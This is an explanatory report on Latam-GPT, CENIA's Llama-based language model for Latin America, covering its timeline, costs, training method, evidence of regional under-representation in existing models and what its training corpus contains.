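# Training data and cultural representation in Latam-GPT

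## What Latam-GPT is and how training text shapes a language model

Latam-GPT is a large language model for Latin America and the Caribbean. It writes text, mainly in Spanish, Portuguese and English, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates the project and presented the model in Santiago on 10 February 2026. The project's stated aim is to make up for a shortage of Latin American data in models from other parts of the world. CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, said in AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026) that those models contain such data, but only as a fairly small proportion.

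CENIA built Latam-GPT from Llama 3.1 70B, a model that the US company Meta had already trained and published. CENIA trained it further on about 297 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text chosen for its regional content. What Latam-GPT writes about Peru or Paraguay may therefore come from this regional corpus or from Meta's original training text, and separating the two is the main difficulty in judging what the corpus achieved.

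### Who is behind it

Accounts of CENIA's status differ. Reuters' *Latin American countries to launch own AI model in September* (2025) called it state-run, which is probably too strong. De Santos (2026), in *What is Latam-GPT*, described it as a private corporation with public funding, and the Buenos Aires Times' *LatAmGPT* (2025) adds that several universities make up the centre and that the state pays for only part of it.

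Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026) give most of the detail on each partner's role in *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025*, an index of AI readiness that CENIA compiles with CEPAL, the United Nations economic commission for the region. CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, contributed money and took part from the beginning, as did Chile's science ministry. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, supplied servers and engineering help. The Data Observatory, a Chilean foundation, processed more than a billion documents and helped design the systems that clean and select them. The ministry also coordinated support from other countries, according to Marca Chile's *Latin America now has its first artificial intelligence model* (2026).

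The partner institutions are universities, libraries, public bodies and foundations that agreed to contribute text or work. CENIA counted more than 30 in early 2025 and more than 75 by the time it published the model.

### From announcement to download

The project ran well behind its announced dates.

- 2023: Work begins. Cambero, writing for Reuters, gives January; Soto and colleagues give October, which is the safer date since it comes from the project's own leadership. OECD's *Latam‑GPT* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, has 2024.
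- February 2025: CENIA announces the project publicly and promises a launch in the middle of the year. Mexico Business News' *Chile Launches Latam GPT in 2025, Matching ChatGPT 3.5 Power* puts the date at June.
- June 2025: Chilean officials now promise September.
- November 2025: September has passed, and Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) still describes a model under construction. CENIA's target by this stage is a preliminary version by the end of the year.
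- 10 February 2026: President Gabriel Boric and the project's backers present Latam-GPT at the studios of Chile's public broadcaster.
- 29 May 2026: The model becomes available for download, going by the date in Featherless' *Llama 3.1 70B LatamGPT SFT 1.0* (2026), a listing by a company that hosts models. The team updates it on 8 June.
- October 2026: Microsoft and CENIA sign a two-year memorandum of understanding. TeleSemana (2026) reports that its first phase gives the project $250,000 in credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, usable until February 2027.

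Some reports date the release to February, including Convergencialatina's *How Latam-GPT was built, the LLM made by and for Latin America* (2026), which says the model came out that month "as a base of code, data and files". Documents from the weeks after the ceremony suggest it had not yet been released. Two days after the ceremony, a briefing by the consultancy Access Partnership, *Launch of the First Open Large Language Model for Latin America* (2026), still listed as open matters the licence terms and whether anyone could download the weights, the numbers needed to run the model. In March, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, tested a range of models on Latin American culture but left the row for LatamGPT blank, with a note that results would follow "using the official release". Two of that paper's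 authors work at CENIA and would presumably have known if the official release had already happened.

Brookings reported that several Chilean municipalities were already testing Latam-GPT in November 2025. In February 2026 there was a ceremony, a description of the model and a promise of free access, but there is no good evidence that the public could download the model before the end of May.

That release consisted of a set of weights named Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0 and a model card, the page that describes a published model. According to a copy of the card on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, the weights alone need about 140 gigabytes of memory, which is too much for an ordinary computer and requires several high-end graphics processors. The card also listed a data catalogue and a technical report as coming "soon", so the first people to download the model could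 test its answers but not inspect the training text.

### How text becomes a model

Latam-GPT is a component on which other people build applications. It is not an interactive chat service, as de Santos points out. The same article misleadingly calls it "a large database". A language model holds only numbers, which are adjusted during training, whereas a database stores documents and retrieves them. The effect of any one document is spread across the model's numbers.

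A short sentence shows how this works: *La mazamorra morada es un postre de Lima*, "mazamorra morada is a dessert from Lima". (The dish is a purple-maize pudding, and one of the things that Karmim and colleagues ask models about.)

Software first cuts the sentence into tokens and replaces each with a number. A common word like *de* is usually one token, while *mazamorra* may break into several. In the ILIA report, Alexandra García, who runs data and partnerships for the project, gives a rule of thumb of four characters per token in Spanish. The pudding sentence has about forty characters, so it makes roughly ten tokens, and 297 billion tokens would make about thirty billion sentences of that length.

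The model's parameters are the numbers it uses to predict the next token from the preceding ones, and Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion of them. Given the text *La mazamorra morada es un postre de*, the model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It might give *maíz* (maize) 30 per cent and *Lima* 2 per cent. Both are sensible continuations, but only one of them comes next in the original sentence.

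Pretraining is the long first stage in which the parameters get their values. They start out random. The training program runs through a huge quantity of text and, at each position, compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows. The penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. For *Lima* at 2 per cent the penalty is 3.9; at 20 per cent it would be 1.6. Over a text of *T* tokens the program tries to reduce the average:

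L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(token *t* | all earlier tokens)

The training algorithm calculates which direction to change each parameter to lower the model's prediction error, adjusts them all very slightly, and moves on to the next batch of text. Nobody has to label the text or write rules about its subjects, such as Peruvian desserts.

Appearing seldom in the text affects a region in two ways. First, the model learns little about it. One sentence about mazamorra morada barely changes the parameters, and it takes many, in different wordings, before *Lima* becomes a likely continuation. Omar Florez, who leads the project's pretraining team, makes this argument in the conference slides *Latam GPT* (Florez, 2026). A small number of words dominate any large collection of web text, while Latin American names and dialect terms are rare and so provide little training signal unless somebody deliberately adds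 more of them. Second, the model tends to adopt the point of view of its sources, because the penalty measures only whether a prediction matches the text. If most of the sentences about a dish come from travel guides, the model will tend to describe the dish as a travel guide would, and more computing on the same sentences does not correct that.

Continued pretraining uses the same procedure and the same penalty, but starts from a model that has already been pretrained. Latam-GPT started from the parameters of Meta's Llama, which already handled Spanish grammar and may well have associated mazamorra morada with Peru to some extent. The new text could strengthen that association, or create it if it was missing. Continued pretraining takes far less text and computing than training from scratch. But the model uses the same parameters for everything else it does, so changes that help with Peruvian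 food can damage, say, its arithmetic. Researchers call a serious loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

After either kind of pretraining, a model only continues text. If asked where mazamorra morada comes from, it may produce three more questions about desserts, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning. They collect requests paired with good answers, such as that question with "It comes from Lima, in Peru", and train the model to produce the answer when given the request. This stage mostly teaches the model how to respond, though it can also teach facts.

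The "SFT" in the published model's name stands for supervised fine-tuning. In late July 2026 the project's page, Hugging Face's *LatamGPT*, listed that version and a much smaller tool for scoring text, but not the model as it was after continued pretraining and before fine-tuning. People outside CENIA would need that intermediate version to isolate the effect of the regional text, because comparing the published model with Llama 3.1 70B shows the combined effect of that text and the fine-tuning examples.

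### "Built entirely in the region"

O'Grady (2026), in *Latin America Takes on Cultural Bias with New AI Language Model*, describes Latam-GPT as "built entirely in the region". Convergencialatina calls it "designed entirely in and for the region", in an item that also names Llama 3.1 as the base model. The project's publicity encourages this reading. The seven-page case study in CEPAL's English edition of the ILIA report calls Latam-GPT the first language model developed in and for Latin America and never mentions Llama.

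The phrase is wrong if taken literally. Florez uses a common estimate that a training run takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 1.26 × 10²³ operations for 70 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. By the same formula, Meta's original run, on the roughly 15 trillion tokens that Florez cites, took about fifty times as much computing. Meta therefore chose about 98 per cent of the text used in the two stages of pretraining. Some of CENIA's work also took place outside the region, since the ILIA report mentions training on AWS servers in the United States.

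According to Brookings, an adapted model inherits its base model's way of splitting words into tokens, its internal design and its cultural biases. Further training can weaken those biases but may not remove them.

The narrower claim that Latam-GPT was "adapted in the region" holds up much better. A largely Latin American team gathered the additional text, decided what to keep, ran the further training and wrote tests for the result. The decision to adapt an existing model is also easy to defend on cost. Florez estimates that training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens would cost $1.2 million, compared with $360,000 for the continued training. Even 2 trillion tokens is less than a seventh of the number Llama was trained on.

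### What it cost

Press reports from the launch give a budget of $550,000. AFP says this came mainly from CAF and CENIA's own resources, and Marca Chile, Chile's promotion agency, also lists agreements with other institutions as a source. The ILIA report instead puts the investment at "close to $3 million" and says most of it was CENIA's own money, with contributions from CAF and others.

The change in order suggests that the two figures count different things. The smaller one looks like the direct funding for developing the first version, with CAF as the largest contributor. Florez's $360,000 for the main training run would fit within it, though that is a rough estimate (the from-scratch run in the same comparison needs nearly seven times the computing but costs only a little over three times as much). The remainder would cover only a small part of more than two years of salaries, so the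 $3 million figure probably includes staff time and the wider project, such as collecting the data and building the tests. No published breakdown confirms either reading, and the larger figure is the project's own account, since Soto directs CENIA and helped coordinate the ILIA report.

Both figures seem to leave out some costs. Meta paid for Llama, and many of the project's more than 100 collaborators worked as volunteers, according to the Chilean outlet TVR. The supercomputer planned for the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile will cost close to $5 million, but it is meant for later versions of the model. The first version ran on AWS. Microsoft's $250,000 for CENIA came after both figures and is computing time, not cash.

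Alejandro Barros, an industrial engineering professor at the University of Chile, told AFP that Latam-GPT has "no chance" against the major models on this budget. According to Marca Chile's account of the launch, Soto says the project was only meant to give people in the region something to build on, never to compete with those models.

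## How Latin America is under-represented in existing models

The argument for Latam-GPT is that existing models handle Latin America badly because little of their training text comes from there. There is good evidence that this text is scarce, though the commonly quoted percentages are unreliable. How well the models handle the region depends on the task. The better ones answer most factual questions about Latin American culture correctly, though fewer than for Spain, and they are much worse at identifying which words people use in Chile.

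### Where the training text comes from

Developers take much of their pretraining text from the web, often through Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes regular snapshots of web pages. Common Crawl also counts the pages by the ending of their address, such as .es for Spain or .mx for Mexico. The counts below are for a snapshot from March 2025, and the last column divides them by rounded population figures.

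| Country | Pages (millions) | Share of all pages | Pages per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 24.2 | 0.88% | about 490 |
| Chile | 6.5 | 0.24% | about 330 |
| Brazil | 43.6 | 1.59% | about 210 |
| Argentina | 8.9 | 0.33% | about 190 |
| Mexico | 8.3 | 0.30% | about 60 |
| Peru | 2.2 | 0.08% | about 60 |

Argentina, Mexico, Chile and Peru together have almost five times as many people as Spain but only slightly more pages. Chile has about two-thirds as many pages per head as Spain, but Mexico and Peru have only about an eighth.

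Counts of web pages by country domain miss many pages because .com and .net addresses, which made up 45 per cent of the pages Common Crawl collected in early 2026, can't be assigned to a country by their endings. South American addresses accounted for 3 per cent and European ones for almost 30 per cent. South America's share was only 0.5 per cent in 2015, but .com and .net made up more than three-quarters of the collection then, so part of the growth probably reflects a change in what Common Crawl collects.

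Adding more Spanish text to a model's training data does not necessarily add more Latin American text. *It's the same but not the same* (Mayor-Rocher et al., 2025) gives two examples. MarIA, a family of models from Spain, drew its Spanish text from Spain's national library, and half of that text was European Spanish. CEREAL, a collection of Spanish documents from the web, also consists mostly of European Spanish. According to Context's *How Latam-GPT is building culturally relevant AI for the region*, much of the data about Latin America comes from Spain or is translated from English. An American textbook translated into Spanish, for example, still uses examples about the United States.

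The later stages of training can also contribute to this under-representation. *SESGO* (Robles, Bernal and colleagues, 2025) quotes the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI acknowledged that it had built and tested its safety measures mostly in English and from a US-centric point of view.

### The claim of 4 per cent Spanish and 2 per cent Portuguese

People often claim that Spanish makes up about 4 per cent of the training data of existing models and Portuguese about 2 per cent. These figures have no clear source, but they most likely come from Common Crawl's table of languages, one of the few public counts of this kind.

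If so, the claim rests on a count of web pages, in which a ten-word page counts as much as a long essay. Common Crawl detects up to three languages on each page, but the table uses only the main one. The table also doesn't show which pages a developer keeps after filtering, how often training repeats them, or how many books and how much code the developer adds.

Other figures are no more reliable. Rivero (2026), in *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*, puts Spanish and Portuguese at "only 2-3%" of training material but gives no source. If that is their combined share, it is at most half the 6 per cent implied by the common claim. W3Techs (2026), a company that surveys web technology, counts whole websites. It found Spanish on 6.1 per cent of them in June 2026, compared with 49.7 per cent for English.

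These figures support the claim that the web has several times more English than Spanish, and that Latin American text is only part of the Spanish. None of them measures tokens in a named model or separates Mexican or Peruvian Spanish from the Spanish of Spain.

### Why models learn rare words poorly

Zipf's law describes how unevenly people use words. In a large body of text, a word's frequency is roughly the frequency of the most common word divided by its own rank:

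f(r) ≈ f(1) / r

Under Zipf's law, the second most common word appears about half as often as the first, and the thousandth about a thousandth as often. Florez uses this law to argue that regional words are rare in global web text because they rank so low in it.

In a billion words of Spanish, the most common word, *de*, might appear 60 million times. If *postre* ("dessert") ranked 2,000th and *sopaipilla*, a fried dough that Chileans make with pumpkin, ranked 200,000th (both ranks are invented), the formula would give 30,000 appearances of *postre* and 300 of *sopaipilla*.

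The training penalty, −ln *p*, shows what this difference does. To keep things simple, treat each word as one token:

- *Sopaipilla*: the model raises its probability for the word from 0.01 per cent to 10 per cent wherever it appears. That is close to learning the word from scratch. The penalty falls by 6.9 each time, or about 2,070 over 300 appearances.
- *Postre*: the model raises its probability from 10 per cent to 12 per cent. The penalty falls by only 0.18 each time, but by about 5,470 over 30,000 appearances.

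So a slight improvement on a common word lowers the total penalty more than twice as much as learning the rare one. Since a model has a limited number of parameters, training tends to use them where they reduce the penalty most. A larger model can learn more rare words.

Zipf's law applies to every country, however, and the names of small towns in Ohio are rare too. The law explains why a model learns little about anything rare, but so much of Latin America is rare in the training data because of the make-up of the web. Deliberately adding regional text can quickly move a word up the ranking. In the example, another 2,700 mentions would make *sopaipilla* as common as the word that ranks 20,000th.

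### Four kinds of error

Complaints about existing models mix several problems together. More regional text should help with some of them much more than with others.

The best-known example mainly involves missing facts. CENIA's engineers asked ChatGPT for the most recent relevant books and novels from Chile, and it listed little besides works by Pablo Neruda, a poet who died in 1973. By the time Context described the test in 2025, the major chatbots also named Gabriela Mistral and José Donoso when asked the same thing. The answers had improved but still did little to address a request for recent books, since Mistral died in 1957 and Donoso in 1996.

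President Boric made a similar complaint at the launch. He contrasted the extensive information available on the siege of Calais with the little available on the siege of Chillán, from Chile's war of independence (Euronews, 2026).

In the Neruda test, ChatGPT also listed some books that did not exist. Alexandra García of CENIA noticed similar factual errors when asking about Latin American women authors, according to The World's *An AI that speaks the languages of Latin America*. These errors occur because a model has to produce a next token whether or not its training text covered the author, and a plausible title is often the most likely continuation.

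In García's other example, a chatbot was asked how people eat sopaipillas in Chile and described fried bread with honey. Chileans typically have them with mustard, chili sauce or syrup. The chatbot's description fits the sopaipillas of New Mexico, so the model probably gave the US dish of the same name, which English-language text covers better, rather than making up a recipe.

AFP reported in February 2026 that ChatGPT depicts the typical Chilean man in a poncho with the Andes behind him. More text about Chile would not correct this stereotype if much of it came from tourist brochures.

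The remaining problem is that models default to the Spanish used in Spain. In late 2025, Brookings described users' complaints that models use Iberian phrases and misread local acronyms.

Anecdotes like these are weak evidence, and systematic tests are more useful. The anecdotes rarely include the model version or the number of attempts, and García's sopaipilla question was already a few years old in 2025. The Neruda question is the only one with a record of newer models doing better. Soto's often-quoted example is weaker still because it is a guess about what a model would do. According to Rivero, Soto told Wired that a model asked for a classroom example would "probably talk about George Washington".

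### LatamQA

LatamQA, a large test by Karmim and colleagues, has 23,499 multiple-choice questions on 20 countries, counting Puerto Rico. (The abstract of one version gives 26,000, and the published record gives about 23,000.) Earlier question sets contained little on the region. Latin America accounts for only 1.6 per cent of the culturally relevant content in Global-MMLU, for example, a well-known multilingual test.

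The team built LatamQA in five steps:

1. Software started from Wikipedia categories such as "Cultura de Chile" and followed their subcategories up to five levels down. A sociologist removed irrelevant branches, such as lists of a school's former pupils. This left 154,000 articles.
2. The team used Wikidata, a database of structured facts linked to Wikipedia, to discard articles that did not concern the country in question.
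3. Team members labelled 500 articles by hand as culturally rich, descriptive (relevant, but mostly lists or technical detail) or irrelevant, and trained a classifier on them to filter the rest. When the classifier marked an article as culturally rich, it was right 87.5 per cent of the time. None of the articles that it marked as either rich or descriptive turned out to be irrelevant.
4. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote questions and answers from each remaining article. It also wrote three wrong answers per question, often using other names or dates from the same article.
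5. Two experts rated 100 questions and rejected two. A check of 100 answers against their articles found no inventions.

The questions are in Spanish or Portuguese, with machine translations into English. The team made a separate set about Spain in a similar way. These are the results in the original languages, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Latin America (Spanish) | Brazil (Portuguese) | Spain | Spain's lead over Latin America (Spanish) |
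|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.2 | 65.9 | 76.0 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.8 | 65.1 | 79.1 | 10.3 |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 71.6 | 69.6 | 81.0 | 9.4 |
| Mistral-small | 78.5 | 77.0 | 84.3 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 81.5 | 80.0 | 88.0 | 6.5 |
| PatagonIA | 82.0 | 81.5 | 86.9 | 4.9 |
| Mistral-medium | 83.9 | 82.6 | 87.1 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-large | 85.4 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 2.2 |

Every model did better on Spain than on Latin America. Within the Mistral family, the gap shrinks as the models get larger, which fits the idea that larger models can store more rare facts. But across families, larger models don't always have smaller gaps. Kimi-K2, one of the largest models tested, has one of the widest.

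Karmim and colleagues also report that models do better in a culture's own language than in English. Every model in their results did better in Latin American Spanish than in English, but Llama 3.1 8B, Kimi-K2 and the large Qwen3 model scored slightly higher in English than in Portuguese.

Part of Spain's lead may come from how the team chose the questions. For Spain, the software went only three levels down Wikipedia's category tree because there were so many articles. Articles near the top are probably about better-known things, which would make the questions easier. Spain's set also contains a larger share of questions about food. Nobody gave both sets to human readers to compare their difficulty, so a two-point gap, such as Mistral-large's, is weak evidence of bias. Gaps of seven to ten points are harder to explain by differences in the questions.

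The choice of Wikipedia probably hides other gaps. Most models have trained on Wikipedia, and a custom that nobody has described there cannot appear in the test. Brazil, Mexico and Argentina also supply more than half of the articles, while Honduras has 180. (CHOCLO, one of CENIA's own tests, draws on Wikidata and probably has a similar bias.)

PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, scored below Mistral-medium, a general-purpose model, and only half a point above GPT-4.1-mini on the Latin American questions in Spanish. Regional specialisation alone did not produce better regional knowledge, and the same could be true for Latam-GPT.

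Latam-GPT's row was blank in March 2026 and seems to have stayed blank, although the acknowledgements thank the project's team for sharing results. The weights also came out without any benchmark numbers, according to the blogger vgaraujov in *Local Knowledge at a Price*. Even a completed row would not show how Latam-GPT compares with Llama 3.1 70B, the model CENIA started from, because LatamQA's results include Llama 3.1 8B but not the 70B version.

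### Vocabulary and stereotypes

Models do much worse on regional vocabulary. Kawasaki (2026), in *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*, tested ten models with a database in which local linguists had marked the usual words for 934 things in each country. For "car", the database lists only *coche* in Spain, but *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche* in Argentina. Each of the 16,637 questions in the main test gave the model all the listed words for a thing and asked it to select those typically used in a given country.

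The score starts from the overlap between the model's selection and the linguists' list, which is the number of words in both divided by the number in either. It then corrects for lucky guesses, so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. For example, the database lists six words for "car". A model that picks *auto* and *coche* for Argentina matches two of the linguists' three words, an overlap of 0.67. The overlap expected by chance is 0.25, so the score is (0.67 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.56. A model that picks *auto* and *carro* scores zero because its overlap is 0.25, the same as chance.

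The ten models scored highest on Spain, averaging 0.38, followed by Argentina at 0.33. Every model scored lowest on Chile, between 0.125 and 0.152, which is about what a crude guessing rule scored across all countries (0.137). Even GPT-4o, the best model overall, averaged only 0.35.

Kawasaki found that scores in this test depended more on how far a country's vocabulary differs from Spain's than on the volume of its digital resources. Chile did badly even though it has far more web pages per head than Mexico or Peru, while Equatorial Guinea, a small African country with little presence on the web, came third. Both results are what you would expect if models often fall back on the usage of Spain, which works well where local usage is similar and badly in Chile.

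The results depend on the question format, though. Kawasaki also asked yes-or-no questions about single words. In that format, Equatorial Guinea came last and the volume of digital resources generally mattered more. Some models answered "no" to almost everything. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, recognised only 1.5 per cent of the words that were in fact usual. Spain came first on average in both formats, but a ranking of countries from one format alone would be unreliable.

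Robles and colleagues tested stereotypes with 4,156 prompts based on Latin American sayings about gender, race, class and migrants. A typical prompt describes two people, such as a black and a white football player, and asks which of them is lazy. Half of the prompts supply the facts needed to answer, and the rest leave them out, so the correct reply is that there is not enough information. They also asked each question in a favourable form, to catch models that choose the same group whatever the question.

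Their bias score combines the error rate with the difference between errors that hurt the disadvantaged group, F(Target), and errors that hurt the other group, F(Other):

bias score = ± √[(1 − accuracy)² + (F(Target) − F(Other))²]

Robles and colleagues conclude that methods for reducing bias in English do not carry over well to Spanish, which matters for Latam-GPT because it is built on a US company's model. But their bias score also depends on accuracy. It rates a model with 50 per cent accuracy and perfectly balanced errors as more biased (0.50) than one with 80 per cent accuracy whose errors all hurt the disadvantaged group (0.28).

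These studies also become outdated quickly. None of them tested the strongest models available in late 2026, so they can't show how much of the gap remains in those models.

### What factual questions miss

A high score on LatamQA means that a model can recognise a fact when the question presents it. The Neruda complaint was about which facts a model brings up on its own. ChatGPT could probably have picked José Donoso out of four names as a Chilean novelist, but it did not mention him when someone asked for Chilean novels. Likewise, a model may know that Argentines eat gnocchi on the 29th of each month and still suggest a Thanksgiving menu to a cook in Buenos Aires. Kawasaki similarly distinguishes between judging which words a country uses and using them unprompted.

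The expected answers may also reflect a point of view. To answer one LatamQA question, a model must identify the social group that Chileans disparage with the word *flaite*. The expected answer is lower-class people who are "socially inadapted and aggressive". A correct answer shows that the model has learned how people use the insult, but not whether the model would describe poor Chileans in the same terms.

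Karmim and colleagues accept that multiple-choice questions cannot capture culture adequately and suggest involving people from the region in building tests. In *Advancing Equitable AI*, Mora-Reyes, Drewyor and Reyes-Angulo (2025) took a similar approach, putting 54 open questions about the region to six models and comparing the replies with those of 12 Latin American internet users. On a scale from −1 to 1, the users' replies were mostly very negative in tone, with medians of −0.85 and −0.96 for the two sets of replies, while ChatGPT's were almost entirely positive, at 0.998. This difference would be hard to find with factual questions.

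With only 12 users, the study is too small to support firm conclusions. Nine of them were men, none was over 35, and the researchers recruited them through Reddit and other forums, where people may be more pessimistic about corruption than the general population. National averages can also hide large differences within a country. A study reported in El Mostrador's *Sesgos en la inteligencia artificial* (2026) compared how models represent people in Chile and the United States, and found marked differences for women, older people, religious people and those with less education.

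## What the corpus contains: sources, countries and size

CENIA responded to this shortage with LatamGPT Corpus 1.0, which it used to train Llama further. The LatamGPT Team (2026) describes the corpus in the model card *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0*. A copy of the card, uploaded by the Hugging Face user StudioRose95, lists about 297 billion tokens, 20 countries and an alliance of more than 75 institutions. Featherless lists the same token count and number of countries under the model's official name, so the copy is probably faithful.

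### What the model card lists

According to the card, the regional text covers Indigenous peoples, food, dialects and languages, historical events, festivities, geography, the arts, humanities and social sciences, media, politics, important figures, mythology, plants and animals, sport, economics and finance, the hard sciences, education, and medicine and health. The card doesn't give the amount of text on each topic. Law is not on the list, although court decisions are one of the few specific kinds of text that anyone has reported in the corpus.

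CENIA's tests of local knowledge cover several of the subjects the team set out to collect data on. Marcelo Mendoza, who leads the work on the tests, mentions food, art, literature, folklore, celebrities and festivities in the ILIA report. Good scores would therefore reveal little about the model's knowledge of subjects the team didn't target.

CENIA should be able to publish a breakdown, since Soto and colleagues describe a data team that classifies texts by geographic origin and theme. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), the technical report on a model for Southeast Asia also made by continued pretraining, already provides something similar. That model's corpus has 150 billion tokens, about half as many as Latam-GPT's. The report lists the corpus's main components, which include instruction data in Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil and Vietnamese; Thai medical reasoning data; code; and texts that pair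 a regional language with English. It also gives the components' sampling weights, which determine how much each contributes to training.

A list of sources without weights doesn't show how much of the training text each source makes up, because a developer can train the model on a small source several times or use only part of a large one. For example, if CENIA had 50 billion tokens from libraries and used them twice, they would make up about a third of the training text.

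The LatamGPT Team promised to put the dataset itself on Hugging Face "soon", but the card had only a placeholder for the link.

### Who contributed, and what

CENIA began with organisations it already knew. Soto and colleagues name six of the first to join:

- Datysoc, a laboratory in Uruguay that works on data and society
- Fundación Vía Libre, an Argentine digital-rights foundation
- INAOE, INFOTEC and CentroGEO, Mexican research centres for astrophysics and electronics, information technology, and geography
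- CRUCH, the council of rectors of Chilean universities

Intelligent CIO LATAM, a trade magazine, adds the National University of Córdoba in Argentina.

Partners did not necessarily supply text. Patricia Díaz, the lawyer who heads Datysoc, describes its main role as making contacts and giving guidance, mostly on copyright. Vía Libre may have helped in a similar way, since it belongs to the same network of organisations working on copyright exceptions. CRUCH could have connected the project with many universities even if it had little text of its own. None of these accounts includes the amount of text that any one organisation supplied.

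The evidence is better for what kinds of text the corpus contains than for who contributed it. In the table, "stated" means someone on the project describes the text as part of the dataset, and "reported" means only an outside account does.

| Kind of text | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| University texts | Florez lists universities as sources; Context mentions universities in Latin America and Spain | Stated, without amounts |
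| Library texts | Florez lists national libraries; Brookings mentions library records from Peru | Stated in general; Peru only reported |
| Records of congresses | Florez lists congresses as sources | Stated, without naming a congress |
| Court decisions from Buenos Aires | Brookings | Reported, without naming a court |
| School textbooks from Colombia | Brookings | Reported, without naming a publisher |
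| Books and Wikipedia entries | Context | Reported |
| Web crawls | Florez shows Common Crawl in Spanish, Portuguese and English; García counts web data in the total | Stated, without a share |
| Synthetic data | Florez includes it in the first version of the dataset | Stated, without a share |
| Python code | Soto and colleagues describe it as an aim | Planned |

Some of these descriptions are vague. "Library records" could mean digitised books or only catalogue entries, which would teach a model the titles of Peruvian books but little about their contents. The evidence on congresses is also limited. Florez presented the project to the science and technology commission of Peru's Congress in 2025 to request data from the country's institutions, but Soto and colleagues don't report the outcome.

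The project has also published a separate Spanish dataset, *red_pajama_es_hq*, on Hugging Face. It has between 100 million and a billion entries and probably consists of web text, since its name suggests that it comes from RedPajama, a public collection that other developers had extracted from Common Crawl. Díaz mentions, without naming it, a database that the project published "last November" and derived from an existing one with an open licence. It is unclear whether any of *red_pajama_es_hq* went into Corpus 1.0.

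The kinds of text also affect what the model can learn. Universities, courts and congresses mostly produce formal writing, whose vocabulary varies less from country to country than that of everyday speech. In Kawasaki's test, models did worst on Chilean words for ordinary things, and a thesis on copper mining is unlikely to contain the Chilean word for a drinking straw. Transcripts of debates are closer to speech, and web forums are closer still. The card's "dialects and languages" could equally mean text written in regional varieties or academic articles about them in standard Spanish. The partners' material is probably better suited to teaching facts about institutions, history and science than to correcting a model that defaults to the Spanish of Spain.

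### Figures that changed

Accounts of the corpus differ widely, partly because it grew and partly because they count different things.

| Date | Source | Text | Tokens | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Context | Over 8 terabytes; nearly 3 million documents | About 70 billion | Over 30 institutions |
| Second half of 2025 | Soto and colleagues | Over 8 terabytes; over 900 gigabytes from partners | 4.5 trillion in all; about 200 billion from partners; target of 300 billion for training | Over 40, in 12 countries |
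| November 2025 | Brookings | Over 8 terabytes | – | Over 30 institutions |
| February 2026 | TVR | – | – | 65 formal alliances; 15 countries |
| March 2026 | Rivero | Over 8 terabytes; 2.6 million documents | – | 33 alliances; 15 countries |
| 2026 (slides) | Florez | – | 300 billion | Over 50 institutions |
| Mid-2026 | LatamGPT Team | – | About 297 billion | Over 75 institutions |
| October 2026 | TeleSemana | – | Over 300 billion | About 60 institutions; 15 countries |

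Rivero's figure of 33 partners in March 2026 matches the ones from 2025 and is probably an old count, so the number did not really fall from 65 in February. The sources also define partners differently. García's count of more than 40 covers "institutions and individuals" with signed agreements. Another 40 were working towards agreements at the time, and 16 of them were already at contract review. If nearly all 40 signed, the total would be roughly the 75 on the model card.

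TeleSemana's later figure of about 60 is harder to explain. It could include only institutions with formal agreements, or it could date from the launch. A larger number of partners doesn't necessarily mean that the corpus grew, because one national library may hold more text than thirty foundations.

The token figures are easier to reconcile. The project aimed for 300 billion and ended up with about 297 billion, which Florez and TeleSemana presumably round. García's 200 billion refers to text from partners. The 70 billion in Context is harder to explain. It may be the amount of text ready in mid-2025, but the model also has exactly 70 billion parameters, so somebody may have confused the two.

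### What the 8 terabytes were

Launch coverage treated the 8 terabytes as the text CENIA trained the model on. An AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, for example, said the model was trained on more than 8 terabytes, "equivalent to millions of books". A rough estimate shows that this training figure is very probably wrong.

García's rule of thumb of four characters per token makes it possible to convert tokens into bytes. A plain letter takes up one byte of storage and an accented letter usually takes two, so a token needs slightly more than four bytes. At four bytes:

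297 billion tokens × 4 bytes ≈ 1.2 trillion bytes = 1.2 terabytes

1.2 ÷ 8 ≈ 15%

This can be checked against the partner figures. If 900 gigabytes correspond to 200 billion tokens, each token takes 4.5 bytes, and the corpus would come to 1.3 terabytes. CENIA would then have selected about 17 per cent of the 8 terabytes of text it had gathered for training.

By the same arithmetic, 8 terabytes of plain text holds about 2 trillion tokens. Florez assumes the same amount when estimating the cost of training a model from scratch, which suggests that the project may have considered using all of its data.

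García's total of 4.5 trillion tokens, however, would take up 18 terabytes at four bytes per token, not the stated 8. The 8 terabytes may measure compressed files, since compression often shrinks text by half or more, although Soto and colleagues call it "plain text". Or one figure may date from before the team removed duplicates and the other from afterwards. The 297 billion tokens are only about 7 per cent of the 4.5 trillion.

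The document counts are a separate puzzle. García compares 800 billion characters to 1.3 million books of 300 pages, which works out at about 2,050 characters a page. That makes it possible to estimate how long the average document would have to be under different readings of the figures:

| If this amount of text | came from this many documents | the average document would have |
|---|---|---|
| 8 terabytes | 3 million | about 1,300 pages |
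| 297 billion tokens | 3 million | 99,000 tokens, or about 190 pages |
| 70 billion tokens | 3 million | 23,000 tokens, or about 45 pages |
| 8 terabytes | 1 billion | about 4 pages |

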